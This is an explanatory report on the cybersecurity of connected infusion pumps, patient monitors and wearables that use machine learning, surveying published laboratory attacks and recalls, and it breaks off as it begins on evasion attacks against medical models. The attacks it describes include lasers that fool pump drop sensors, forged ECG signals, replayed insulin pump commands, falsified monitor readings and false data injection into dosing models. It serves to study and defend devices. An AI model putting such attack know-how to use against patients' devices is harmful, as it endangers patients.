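# Cybersecurity of connected infusion pumps, patient monitors and wearables that use machine learning

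## Where is the machine learning in these devices, and what does securing it mean?

An infusion pump pushes a drug or fluid into the body at a set rate. A patient monitor shows vital signs such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen at the bedside, and sounds an alarm when one of them goes out of range. A wearable, such as a watch, a chest patch or a glucose sensor on the arm, takes similar measurements during daily life. Many of these devices once worked alone but now send data over Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or mobile networks to phones, hospital servers and cloud services. Some of that data reaches a machine-learning component, a part of the device or its software whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as rules.

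Securing such a device means keeping outsiders from reading its data, changing what it does or stopping it. Machine learning gives attackers another target, because someone who cannot break into a pump may still manage to feed false measurements to the software that calculates the dose. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) calls this false data injection and describes it as the easiest attack on these systems to carry out and the hardest to detect. How much it matters depends on how much machine learning the devices contain, and pumps in particular contain less than the research literature tends to suggest.

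### How many authorised devices use AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, publishes a list of those that use AI. It last updated the list on 4 September 2026, according to its device news page, *CDRH New* (2026). That version has 1,614 entries, the latest with a decision date of 29 June 2026, according to a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Authorisations of these devices rose from 235 in 2024 to 335 in 2025.

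Few FDA-approved AI-based medical devices are pumps, monitors or wearables. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* lists 1,230 in radiology and 154 in cardiology. The remaining devices, roughly 230, cover all other specialties and include insulin software.

The total is also approximate. On the page that hosts the list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA explains that it finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications, and warns that the list is not comprehensive. A device can be left off if its manufacturer never mentions the learned component in public. The list may also include devices that have no learned component, as the insulin products show.

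### Pumps

A nurse programs a hospital infusion pump, or a server sends it the order over the network. The pump compares the order with a drug library, a table of permitted doses that the hospital pharmacy maintains, then drives a motor and sends its log back to the server. None of these steps needs a trained model, and machine learning inside hospital infusion pumps appears to be rare. Mitra and colleagues examined fifteen authorised machine-learning devices from across medicine, and none was a hospital infusion pump. IntuitionLabs cites an October 2023 count in which fewer than ten of the 691 AI devices then listed were in the general hospital category, where the FDA's rules place infusion pumps. The pump is still a networked computer that controls a drug, so most of its security problems have nothing to do with AI.

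Dosing software has a larger role in insulin pumps. In automated insulin delivery, a worn sensor called a continuous glucose monitor (CGM) estimates glucose every few minutes and sends each reading by radio to a control algorithm on the pump or a phone. The algorithm changes the insulin flow, commonly every five minutes, without a clinician's approval.

Mitra and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the systems then on the market were not machine-learning devices, and that some used model-predictive control. A model-predictive controller contains equations for how insulin and food move glucose. At each step it computes the glucose curve that different series of doses would produce, scores each curve by its distance from the target plus a penalty for abrupt dosing, delivers the first dose of the best series, and starts again with the next reading. The review *Closed-loop therapy* adds two other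 kinds of controller. Fuzzy logic turns clinicians' rules of thumb into graded instructions. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller sets the insulin rate u from the glucose error e, the gap between the reading and the target:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate of change, and the constants K set their weights. Engineers tune those constants, but nobody trains the formula on many patient records.

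So the claim holds for the established systems, but it is harder to judge for newer ones. The iLet Bionic Pancreas starts with only the user's body weight and then adapts, as *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* describes. Diabeloop, a French company whose DBLG2 controller the FDA cleared in December 2025, calls its algorithms "self-learning". The MiniMed Flex, which the FDA cleared in March 2026, has an "adaptive algorithm", according to Patient Care Online's *FDA Clears Smartphone-Controlled Insulin Pump for Children, Adults With Diabetes* (2026).

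These words could equally describe a trained neural network or a controller that re-estimates a few numbers for each patient, so the evidence does not support calling all three products machine learning. For security, that label matters less than whether a controller adjusts itself to past readings, because false readings could then continue to affect it after the attack ends.

The other group of insulin products advises patients, who inject the insulin themselves. The best-known example is d-Nav, from the Michigan company Hygieia, for adults with type 2 diabetes. Mitra and colleagues list it as reinforcement learning, meaning software that improves its dosing policy from the results of earlier doses. Hygieia's account, in the FDA summary that Innolitics' *d-Nav System* reproduces, describes something closer to arithmetic. The software changes the dose in proportion to how far the patient's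 glucose is from a fixed target range. It caps most changes at 20 per cent and raises a dose no more than once a week. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the product under "Calculator, Drug Dose".

According to the public record, d-Nav is a rule-based calculator, so it is a weak example of machine learning in dosing. Hygieia may still use a learned component that it did not describe, since the FDA cautions that public summaries omit most of an application's contents.

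d-Nav's rules affect what an attacker could achieve with false data. The system can lower a dose after a single low reading, but an increase depends on a week's average. Each increase is capped at 20 per cent, or 30 per cent on treatment plans that combine long-acting and mealtime insulin. An attacker would therefore have to distort a week of readings to raise a 20-unit dose by at most 4 units, or 6 on the combined plans. At the 20 per cent cap, four such weeks would roughly double the dose, unless it first reached one of the system's ceilings.

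Other diabetes apps are harder to judge because their makers do not publish the method they use. For four of the five diabetes products in Mitra and colleagues' comparison, the listed technique is the researchers' best guess. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) uses a published glucose predictor in its experiment in place of the undisclosed model in the Dreamed Advisor Pro, a dosing adviser. Findings about the models in such products are often based on substitutes like this one.

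### Monitors

A bedside monitor takes its signals from electrodes on the chest, a cuff or a pressure line in an artery, and a clip on the finger. It processes the signals itself, then sends them over the hospital network to a central station and sometimes to a server for further analysis. The output ultimately goes to a nurse or doctor. Most alarms don't use machine learning. The monitor compares a number with a limit that staff have set.

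The Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index, which Edwards Lifesciences developed and the FDA authorised in 2018, uses a machine learning model trained on recorded arterial pressure waveforms. It turns the shape of a patient's waveform into a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that blood pressure will soon fall too low. Staff can act on the score before the pressure drops, but this also means that they cannot check it against the pressure on the screen.

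The clearest example of machine learning applied to heart rhythm is the Cardiologs ECG Analysis Platform, which runs a deep neural network over recordings from portable ECG monitors rather than bedside monitors and marks suspected arrhythmias for a clinician. Elnawawy and colleagues, who include Cardiologs among their examples, doubt that the clinician can serve as the safeguard, because physiological signals vary widely even between patients with the same condition, and the person reading the result often lacks the patient's earlier recordings for comparison.

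Some monitors work without touching the patient, such as Oxehealth Vital Signs, which estimates pulse and breathing rate from a camera in the room. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that such shared equipment collects data from many people, so an attacker who controlled it for long enough could also corrupt the data that developers use to train later models.

### Wearables

A smartwatch shines light into the skin and measures the reflection to get the timing and shape of each pulse. Software on the watch and the paired phone looks for patterns and notifies the wearer. Apple's irregular rhythm notification, authorised in 2018, looks for signs of atrial fibrillation. Its hypertension notification, cleared in September 2025, reviews 30 days of pulse data at a time for signs of chronic high blood pressure, but does not report a blood pressure figure. Apple built the hypertension notification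 with machine learning, using data from studies with more than 100,000 participants in total.

Neither feature treats anyone, so errors cause harm slowly, through the decisions people make. A false notification sends a healthy person to the doctor, and an ill person may stay home if no notification appears.

A CGM is a wearable too, but its readings can drive a pump within minutes. The category is still growing, and in August 2026 the FDA announced the first wearable that continuously tracks both glucose and ketones, acids that build up dangerously when the body lacks insulin. Whether a worn sensor belongs in the high-risk group depends on the device it is connected to by radio.

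### Where the model runs

A model can run on the device, on the user's phone or on a server. When it runs on the device, data travels the shortest distance and is accessible to few outsiders, but the processor is small and updates may be slow to arrive.

Elnawawy and colleagues judged that software people install on equipment they already own, such as a phone, has a broader threat surface than software a company sells inside its own hardware, because every combination of handset and operating system has its own flaws. The trend is still towards phones. For example, the MiniMed Flex is an insulin pump that the user controls from a smartphone.

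Running the model on a cloud server lets the manufacturer monitor and repair it in one place, but it also means that one attack could affect many patients and that the device depends on a network connection. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, trace the full route that data takes in an insulin system. A glucose meter sends a reading to a phone, which forwards it to a model in the cloud. The predicted dose comes back to the phone, which displays it or passes it to a pump. An attacker could alter the data at any of those steps.

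Hygieia offers d-Nav, which recommends insulin doses, in four configurations. The function that recommends the next dose always runs on the phone. The function that revises the underlying insulin instructions runs on the phone in two configurations and on Amazon's cloud in the other two. Patients type in their readings or let a linked meter send them through the cloud. Hygieia argued that a lost connection does little harm, since a revised breakfast dose is not due until the next breakfast, about 24 hours later. An automated pump that doses every five minutes would not have that much time to reconnect. In d-Nav's labelling, Hygieia advises prescribers to keep the whole calculation on the phone for patients without reliable coverage.

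Moving the model does not protect its inputs, however. In a scenario from Elnawawy and colleagues, the pump and the cloud server are assumed to be secure, but the attacker still succeeds by changing readings between the glucose meter and the phone. The problem is worse because nobody designs the whole system. Patients and clinics assemble it after the sale from several brands, whereas a car maker usually integrates its own parts, as Hallajiyan and colleagues note. The Dreamed Advisor Pro, for example, works with nine models of CGM and every approved finger-prick meter, and its manufacturer cannot know which of them a given patient will connect.

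### What an attacker can take away

Security engineers classify damage by which of three properties it affects. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means nobody has altered the data, the software or the commands without authority. Availability means people can use the device and its data when they need them.

Hospitals have long worried most about confidentiality, because stolen records are common and costly. For a device that doses or raises alarms, integrity and availability matter more. A leaked glucose history can damage a patient's privacy, but changing a glucose reading from 70 to 250 mg/dL can lower the patient's blood sugar dangerously if the software responds with insulin. A monitor that stops working during a cardiac arrest can harm the patient even if no data has been altered.

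Elnawawy and colleagues show that read access can be serious in a connected system, even if it looks minor in a single device. An attacker who exploits a confidentiality flaw in the phone to see meal times and recent insulin doses can forge glucose readings that look plausible for that patient at that hour. The model is then more likely to accept the forged readings, which can let the attacker tamper with the dose.

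Encryption also cannot ensure that data is valid. Data is authentic if it came unaltered from the expected source, and valid if it is also a true measurement of the patient. Electromagnetic interference aimed at a glucose sensor, or a sensor that has slipped out of place, can produce a reading that is authentic but wrong. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of FDA adverse event reports on machine-learning devices in which more than 80 per cent of the events involved missing or faulty data capture. The reports do not prove that attacks occurred, but they suggest that bad input is already the usual way for these devices to fail.

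### Four things people call a requirement

Manufacturers, consultants and hospitals use the word "requirement" for documents with very different legal force. Law is binding. When the FDA cleared d-Nav, it reminded Hygieia in the clearance letter of duties under statute and regulation, including registering the device, labelling it truthfully and reporting adverse events. Congress has since added cybersecurity duties for "cyber devices", roughly those with software that can connect to the internet.

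Guidance sets out how a regulator thinks a company can satisfy the law. A company may choose another way, but must then persuade the reviewers that it satisfies the law. Draft guidance carries even less weight. The FDA document that deals most directly with attacks on medical AI, including data poisoning and model evasion, came out as a draft in January 2025.

Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish technical standards, which are voluntary by default. Hygieia analysed d-Nav's risks under ISO 14971, the standard for risk management of medical devices. The FDA keeps a list of recognised standards, and a manufacturer can declare conformity with one as part of its evidence.

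Good practice is even less binding. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices, but a company can ignore them without breaking the law. A hospital can make a standard or a principle binding on its own suppliers by writing it into the purchase contract.

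## How have real pumps, monitors and wearables been attacked, and has anyone been harmed?

Security researchers have hacked infusion pumps, patient monitors and wearables many times, usually in a laboratory and on equipment they had bought. They have changed doses, faked heartbeat readings and stopped alarms from sounding. No attacker is publicly confirmed to have injured a patient this way. Most of the documented harm from cyberattacks comes from ransomware, software that locks a hospital's computers until someone pays.

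Hardly any of these attacks targeted a machine-learning component. They still matter for devices that use machine learning, because the model depends on the same sensors, radio links and servers as the rest of the device.

### The sensor

An attacker can attack a sensor without a password by changing the physical signal before the device turns it into data. Park, Son and colleagues (2016) gave the best demonstration of this on an infusion pump in *This ain’t your dose*. They tested two commercial pumps with European safety certification, the JSB-1200 from JYM Medical Technology and the BYS-820 from Beyond Medical Devices.

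Both pumps measure flow by counting drops. A clip around the drip chamber shines infrared light across it to a receiver, and each falling drop briefly dims the light. The volume of one drop depends on the tubing and is known in advance, so the pump can calculate the flow from the count. If too few drops arrive, the JSB-1200 runs its motor faster.

The team extracted the software from one of the chips in the JSB-1200. The software registers a drop whenever the receiver's voltage falls sharply below its recent average, and it never checks whether the light is too bright overall. An infrared laser aimed at the receiver can therefore make the pump speed up or slow down. A steady beam floods the receiver so that real drops no longer cause a noticeable dip in voltage, and the pump speeds up to make up for flow that seems to be missing. A flickering beam causes dips that the software counts as drops,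 so the pump slows down.

The JSB-1200 sounds an alarm if drops stay missing too long or come too quickly. Park and colleagues avoided the alarm by alternating the two effects, which kept the total drop count close to the expected number.

When set to 30 mL an hour, the JSB-1200 should deliver 5 mL in ten minutes, but under attack it delivered more than three times as much. At 60 mL an hour, the researchers could roughly double the ten-minute volume of 10 mL or cut it to about 6 mL. At 90 mL an hour they could not raise it, because blinding the sensor had no effect on this pump's speed above about 76 mL an hour. The BYS-820 never sped up, so the attack could only cause underdosing on that model.

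The attacker needs a line of sight to the pump but no network connection. Most of the experiments used a laser 10 cm away. The researchers also succeeded from 12 metres with a cheap laser pointer, although the narrow beam was hard to aim. The infrared light would be invisible to anyone at the bedside. The paper records no response from either manufacturer. It covers only two models, and many pumps have no drop sensor.

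Manufacturers add a drop sensor to make a pump safer. Park and colleagues cite one set of safety requirements that calls for an alarm when the flow exceeds the programmed rate by more than 10 per cent for over 15 minutes, but that alarm is useless if the attacker controls the flow measurement. The pump could also calculate the flow from its motor speed, and comparing the two figures might have exposed the attack.

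In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) attacked heart monitoring in another way, using electromagnetic waves to create a false signal in the wires that lead from the electrodes to the device. A heartbeat measured at the skin is only about a thousandth of a volt, so a fairly weak field can drown it out. Medical devices filter out high frequencies, so the team transmitted at the frequencies of the heartbeat itself, which the devices cannot filter out.

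In one test, researchers connected an ECG machine to a simulator that imitated ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that kills within minutes if untreated. They then broadcast a forged heartbeat, and the machine displayed a pulse of 66 beats a minute. The conditions favoured the attacker because the team had left two of the leads disconnected and placed them within 5 cm of the antenna, so the test does not show that someone could do this from across a ward.

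The same researchers tested three implantable defibrillators and a pacemaker. In open air, with a transmitter of about 10 watts, they stopped the devices from pacing at distances between 0.68 and 1.57 metres, and made one defibrillator deliver a shock from as far as 1.67 metres. Salt water, which stands in for body tissue, removed most of the effect. When the team fully submerged the devices and their leads, they could not stop the pacing. With a defibrillator implanted in a synthetic human body, the antenna had to be within 8 cm for the attack to work.

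An ECG patch on the chest would not have that protection, because its electrodes and wiring are outside the body.

### The radio link

Insulin pumps were the first of these devices to draw wide attention, because patients controlled them with a wireless remote. In 2011 Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher who has diabetes, showed that he could control an insulin pump by radio using its serial number and a type of USB transmitter sold on eBay. He could also interfere with the signal from a glucose sensor so that the receiving device displayed wrong readings. Barnaby Jack, another researcher, then wrote a program that didn't need the serial number. It searched for nearby pumps and could make one deliver its maximum dose repeatedly, as Park and colleagues recount.

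In 2018 Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts showed that they could make Medtronic pumps deliver extra insulin. McKee and Laulheret (2021), in a review of earlier pump research, attribute this to unencrypted messages and a replay attack, in which the attacker records a genuine command and sends it again later. The attacker does not need to understand the message, because the pump accepts the recording as a new command.

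In 2018 Medtronic told users how to switch off the remote-control feature when they were not using it. Its security bulletin on the MiniMed 508 and Paradigm pumps is dated 27 June 2019, the date of the recall. The FDA advised patients to change to newer models because Medtronic could not adequately fix the old ones with a software update. In October 2021 the company told people to stop using the remotes altogether. It had concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits, according to The Verge Today's *Medtronic recall insulin pump controller cybersecurity hack* (2021). Medtronic knew of no case in which anyone had used the attack on a patient.

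Eight years passed between Radcliffe's demonstration and the recall. In an automated insulin system, his forged commands would bypass the control algorithm and its dosing limits, but his forged glucose readings would go through the algorithm and still be subject to those limits.

Newer wearables mostly communicate by Bluetooth, which has security features that the old pump radios lacked. But manufacturers usually buy the Bluetooth chip and its software from a supplier, so one supplier's mistake can affect many products. *FDA Warns of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Pacemakers, Blood Glucose Monitors* (Brennan, 2020) describes twelve such flaws, together known as SweynTooth, which could let an unauthorised person stop a device, make it malfunction or get past its security.

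Manufacturers also make mistakes of their own. In August 2026 Blue Goat Cyber's *Medical Device Cybersecurity News* (2026) reported flaws in three products for home use:

- The Flow Neuroscience FL-100, a brain-stimulation headset, has Bluetooth credentials written permanently into it. Someone nearby could use them to bypass the safety controls and change the stimulation.
- The Pulsetto, which stimulates the vagus nerve, has an undocumented way in that could allow overstimulation.
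- The Mira hormone monitor and its Android app have weaknesses that could let an attacker take over a user's account from a distance.

Blue Goat Cyber sells security services to device manufacturers, and its newsletter does not mention an attack on any user. The first two flaws are more worrying because those products act on the body.

Glucose meters only measure, but people use the readings to choose insulin doses. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advisory *Apollo Pharmacy Blood Glucose Monitoring System APG-01 BT* (2026) covers a Bluetooth meter sold in India. An attacker could obtain health information or prevent the owner from connecting to the meter. The advisory's summary does not say that an attacker could change a reading. According to Blue Goat Cyber, the manufacturer did not answer CISA's requests to coordinate, and no fix was available.

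### The hospital network

An attacker on the hospital network can reach many devices without being near them. In 2018 Douglas McKee, then at the security company McAfee, falsified vital signs sent from a bedside monitor to the central station where nurses watch several patients at once. The monitor sent its readings unencrypted and the station did not verify the sender, so a computer on the same network could pose as the monitor. Within seconds, McKee made the station show a flat line instead of a normal heart rate.

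The bedside screen still showed the true heart rate, so a nurse who walked to the bed would have noticed the contradiction. A model running on a server would receive only the forged readings.

The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2022-4992* (2026) describes a similar weakness in older software on Dräger's Infinity M540 and Infinity Acute Care System monitors. An attacker could insert false data, change alarm limits, or send so much traffic that the equipment restarts and loses its network functions. Mondoo's *CVE-2022-4992* rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

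Changing an alarm limit may be more dangerous than forging a heart rate, because nothing looks wrong until the patient deteriorates and the alarm stays silent. A second entry, NVD's *CVE-2019-25724* (2026), covers the Infinity M300, a monitor that patients wear as they move around the hospital. Repeated forced restarts can put it into a fault state in which it stops monitoring and sounding alarms until someone restarts it by hand. Both entries date from June 2026, but their identifiers are from 2022 and 2019 and the affected software is old. They are late records of known kinds of flaw and should not count as evidence that monitors became less secure in 2026.

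Early research on infusion pumps concentrated on the drug library. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, Rios found in 2015 that anyone on the hospital's network could load a new library onto certain Hospira pumps and raise the dose limits. A higher limit removes the check that would otherwise catch a dangerous order, whether from an attacker or from a nurse who has typed an extra zero, but it does not by itself change a dose. The US government's industrial security team went further, warning that unauthorised users could alter the amount the pumps delivered and judging that an attacker would need little skill.

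Two years later, the same team published eight flaws in the Medfusion 4000, a wireless pump from Smiths Medical. Mezher (2017), in *DHS Warns of 8 Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Smiths Medical Wireless Infusion Pumps*, reported that an attacker would need more skill here but might gain remote access and affect how the pump worked.

McAfee's 2021 work on a B. Braun pump is the most complete demonstration of an attack on a hospital product. McKee and Laulheret, working with the medical security company Culinda, studied the Infusomat Space pump and the SpaceStation, the docking unit that connects it to the network. They found five new flaws and combined them with older ones into an attack that could change a patient's drug dose. SecurityWeek reports that the most serious flaw, rated 9.7 out of 10, is that the device does not verify who is sending it commands.

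The pump would display what was prescribed while delivering something else, according to Trellix, the successor to McAfee's business-security division. The attack changes stored settings that the pump uses to convert an ordered rate into motor movement, so the motor moves too much or too little fluid even though the nurse's order is correct. The wrong dose would begin the next time someone used the pump, according to HIPAA Journal. Staff might not notice until the patient had received a substantial amount, and might then attribute the error to a malfunction.

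McAfee told B. Braun about the flaws on 11 January 2021. In May, B. Braun informed its customers and a group that healthcare organisations use to share information about threats. HealthITSecurity reported that B. Braun said the flaws affected older software and that it had received no reports of attacks on customers. McAfee agreed that the newest version blocked the first step of the attack, but warned that an attacker could look for another way into the network and that hospitals still widely used the vulnerable versions.

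An attacker must first get onto the hospital network, and old pumps can expose the Wi-Fi credentials for it. Rapid7 (2022) found that battery units for Baxter's Spectrum pumps store these credentials. Someone with physical access to a pump could attach a battery unit bought online, let the pump copy the credentials to it, and take it away. This alone would not give any patient a wrong dose, but it would give the thief a way onto the wireless network that the pumps use. A hospital that sells or discards a pump with its battery could reveal the same credentials.

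An attacker can also change a dose without forging anything. Lu and colleagues (2025), whose abstract appears in IVTEAM's *Infusion pump cybersecurity issues*, overloaded a syringe pump with network traffic and altered its operation, which could cause it to deliver too much or too little drug. Their pump was an open-source design, so the result does not apply directly to the pumps hospitals buy, but it suggests that designers should keep motor control separate from the software that handles network messages.

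### The firmware

The best-known recent case involves the firmware (the software stored on the device itself) of the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor from the Chinese company Contec Medical Systems. Hospitals, clinics and home patients in the United States and Europe use it, sometimes under another brand name, such as Epsimed MN-120.

On 30 January 2025, CISA published *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, a report on a patient monitor. An outside researcher had reported a flaw and odd network traffic, which CISA investigated while checking Contec's proposed fixes. In all three firmware versions CISA examined, the monitor contacts a fixed internet address, copies any files it finds there over its own programs, and later runs them. It does not check who made the files or record which programs it overwrites. The address belonged to a university with no evident connection to the device.

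CISA also found that the monitor sends patient data to that address after it starts up. To confirm this, its researchers built a simulated network, invented a patient and attached a blood pressure cuff, an oxygen sensor and ECG equipment to the monitor. The monitor immediately began streaming data to a computer standing in for the one at the university's address. On the real internet, they saw the monitor try to connect but saw no exchange with the university.

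Contec's second attempted fix left the network port switched off at start-up, but this did not help because the suspicious function switched the port back on before connecting. CISA considered the function very unlikely to be an ordinary update system, since those normally verify files and track versions.

*Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, by the security company Claroty, reached a different conclusion. Claroty's researchers bought a monitor and read the firmware from its memory chip. They found the supposedly hidden address printed in Contec's manuals and in those of companies that resell the monitor. According to the manuals, the hospital should assign that address to its own central station, so the monitor is meant to connect to the nurses' computer. Contec's mistake was to choose a public internet address instead of one reserved for private networks.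 If the hospital has not set up its network as the manual describes, the monitor's messages can leave the building.

Claroty's researchers could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor while it booted. When they looked up the public address, it had no files available for the monitor to copy.

Davila Loranca agrees with Claroty in *Healthcare Monitors at Risk Beyond a Backdoor*, an analysis written for the security company Palo Alto Networks. Davila Loranca points out that the program displays error messages when the connection fails, which would be strange in a function meant to stay secret. Davila Loranca also found addresses from the same range in the installation instructions for a Dräger central station.

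CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* (2025), revised on 25 February, still uses the word "backdoor" but explains that the function starts when someone tries to update the monitor from the menu. It adds a second function, reported by Claroty, that starts when someone presses a button at a certain point during booting. An attacker could therefore replace the software by either route only if someone at the monitor started the update.

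The monitor's other flaws do not depend on such help. In its default configuration, it sends unencrypted data to the public address whenever a patient is connected. A separate memory error, rated 9.8 out of 10, could let an attacker run programs on the monitor remotely. CISA warned that someone could attack every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at once.

Bad design explains the evidence better than espionage does, because the manual lists the address, which a spy would probably have hidden. But the analyses cannot show what Contec's engineers intended, and both Claroty and Palo Alto Networks sell products that protect hospital devices. Intent matters for trade policy and for deciding whether to trust the manufacturer's other products, but it matters less for the patient, because a stranger can misuse a careless design too. Claroty had already demonstrated this on stage in 2022. Its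 researchers posed as the expected server, which let them install their own software on the monitor, fake vital signs and make the device inoperable, as ransomware would.

A compromised monitor can endanger a patient by reporting false measurements. A falsely normal heart rate on the screen can delay treatment for a patient whose heart is failing, and software that receives the monitor's data may raise or withhold an alert without anyone looking at the patient. Davila Loranca understates this risk by arguing that a compromised monitor does not directly threaten a patient's life because it only displays measurements, but accepts that false ones could lead staff to take the wrong action.

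The eventual patch, announced on 2 July 2025, removes the monitors' network connection, so only someone in the room with the patient can use them, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025). The FDA told patients and clinicians not to try installing the patch because it takes specialised expertise. It told those who relied on remote monitoring to unplug the device and find another. The FDA also said it had authorised the monitor only with a wired connection, although some units on sale had Wi-Fi or mobile data.

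The case still has political effects in the United States. In May 2026, Republican senator Cotton asked the FDA and CISA to review Chinese-made medical devices cleared before 29 March 2023, when new cybersecurity duties for manufacturers took effect (Cotton, 2026).

A San Diego company began a recall on 24 October 2025 after the FDA wrote to it about possible cybersecurity problems in several of its devices (AI Analytics, *FDA recall Z-1146-2026*, 2026). A nearby record, AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1154-2026*, lists Edan Diagnostics and its iM8 series of patient monitors, and probably belongs to the same action. The first record does not describe the problems, so readers cannot judge from it how serious they were.

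### The server and the cloud

Public evidence is scarcest for the servers behind these devices, probably more because researchers lack access to them than because they are secure. Anyone can buy a used pump and take it apart, but testing a manufacturer's live server without permission may be illegal and could interrupt patients' care.

Medtronic took a copy of its CareLink Network, which doctors use to follow patients with pacemakers and defibrillators, to a security conference. The copy was separate from the working system, so outside researchers could attack it safely. They found four flaws, which Medtronic fixed on its own servers in December 2025 (Medtronic, 2025). Neither patients nor hospitals had to do anything. Fixing a flaw in a pump's firmware, by contrast, may require a technician to visit every pump.

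The patient's end of the same system is harder to protect. Patients with a Medtronic heart implant keep a MyCareLink monitor at home to send the implant's data to the network. CISA's *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor* (2025) describes an unencrypted file system and a built-in user account with an empty password. An attacker needs physical access to the monitor to exploit either. Medtronic (2025) called the findings low-risk, said that they would not directly harm a patient, and began sending out automatic updates in June 2025. It released the last of them on 7 May 2026, so the process took almost a year even with automatic updates.

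Hospitals also connect devices to patient records through shared software such as Mirth Connect, which passes messages between systems that use different formats. Medtronic published a bulletin about Mirth Connect in November 2023, and CISA issued an advisory about it on 1 December 2026, listed by JVN (2026), a Japanese vulnerability service. A flaw in this kind of software can affect data from many brands of device, even if every device is secure.

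The number of advisories is a poor guide to which devices are most at risk. CISA's *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories* lists ten medical advisories between March and August 2025. Nine concern software for viewing or storing medical images, and the tenth concerns the MyCareLink monitor. Imaging software is easy to obtain and test, often without special equipment, which alone could explain much of the difference.

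No one has published a demonstration of changing a commercial pump's dose by taking over the manufacturer's cloud service. The attack is still plausible for systems that calculate doses on a server.

### The record of harm

Manufacturers and regulators have said they know of no attacks on patients through these flaws. Medtronic said this about its insulin pumps in 2021 and its MyCareLink monitor in 2025, and B. Braun said it about the Infusomat. The FDA knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths connected with the Contec monitor when it last updated its notice in July 2025. Tech Briefs' *Improving the Security of Sensors in Implantable Medical Devices* reports that the *Ghost Talk* researchers knew of no case in which a hacker had corrupted an implanted heart device, and thought that doing so outside a laboratory would be extremely difficult.

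These statements are good evidence against a large campaign, because hospitals would very likely have noticed if an attacker had changed the doses of hundreds of patients. The statements are weaker evidence against a single, careful attack. The altered B. Braun pump would look as if it had malfunctioned, and the Contec monitor keeps no list of the files it overwrites. Investigators with no reason to suspect an attack might return the device to service or send it for repair, and the evidence could be lost.

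Ordinary failures are common, so a hidden attack would also be easy to miss among them. Two recent examples, neither of which involved an attacker, affected insulin pumps. In 2025 Tandem Diabetes Care issued a correction for certain t:slim X2 pumps because a speaker fault could stop insulin delivery. ACP's *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) lists 700 reported adverse events and 59 injuries. In March 2026 Insulet warned that some Omnipod 5 pods might have tears that reduce the insulin a patient receives. By 17 April it had reported 29 serious injuries associated with the problem, according to Healthcare Brew (2026).

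An unexplained rise in glucose is therefore much more likely to come from a problem with the pump or tubing than from a hacker. The same figures show that a wrong or missed dose can injure people quickly, so an attack could cause serious harm even though none is known.

Attackers have so far had little reason to tamper with a pump. A criminal who wants money can lock a hospital's computers and demand payment without learning how any medical device works. In its account of the B. Braun research, Trellix accepts that ransomware is the greater danger for now but expects attackers to look for other targets as hospitals improve their defences.

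Ransomware has contributed to at least one death. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that analyses blood samples for several London hospitals. A year later King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, was one of several contributing factors.

An earlier case in Germany shows how hard it is to prove that a cyberattack caused a death. In September 2020 ransomware forced Düsseldorf's university hospital to turn away emergency patients. A seriously ill woman died after an ambulance took her to Wuppertal instead. Prosecutors considered charges over her death but concluded that they could not prove the delay had caused it, since she might have died anyway.

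Health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals using records from Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people. In 2023 they reported that patients already in hospital when an attack struck were more likely to die there. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The estimate comes from comparing death rates, so it does not identify particular victims, and it leaves out patients who were not on Medicare.

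Surveys by security companies often give more alarming figures, but they rest on weaker evidence. In 2021 the Ponemon Institute questioned 597 IT and security staff at healthcare organisations for Censinet, which sells risk-management software. Among those whose organisation had suffered a ransomware attack, 22 per cent said the attack had increased patient mortality. These staff were giving their opinions, which were not checked against patient records, so the figure is not a death rate and does not prove that 22 per cent of attacks killed someone.

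Hospitals can also lose their systems without an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. Researchers led by Jeffrey Tully at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disrupted services at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined. Some of these services dealt directly with patient care, but the study did not measure injuries. Such an outage has the same immediate effect on a connected pump or monitor as an attack on the server. The device stops receiving orders, model outputs or updates, and the patient's safety depends on what the device can still do without them.

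## How can falsified data mislead a medical model?

A trained model works only from the numbers it receives, so anyone who can change those numbers can change its output. An attacker can make a crude change, such as replacing a normal glucose reading with a very high one, and even a model that works perfectly will then forecast high glucose. The change can also be so slight that a cardiologist still sees the same heart rhythm while the model reports a different one. Researchers call it an evasion attack when the attacker has computed the change to make a trained model go wrong.

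Evasion attacks on heart and glucose models succeed very often when tested in software. One attack performed much worse when researchers tried it with real electrodes and a volunteer. None of the experiments described here targeted a model in a commercial product.

### Computing the change

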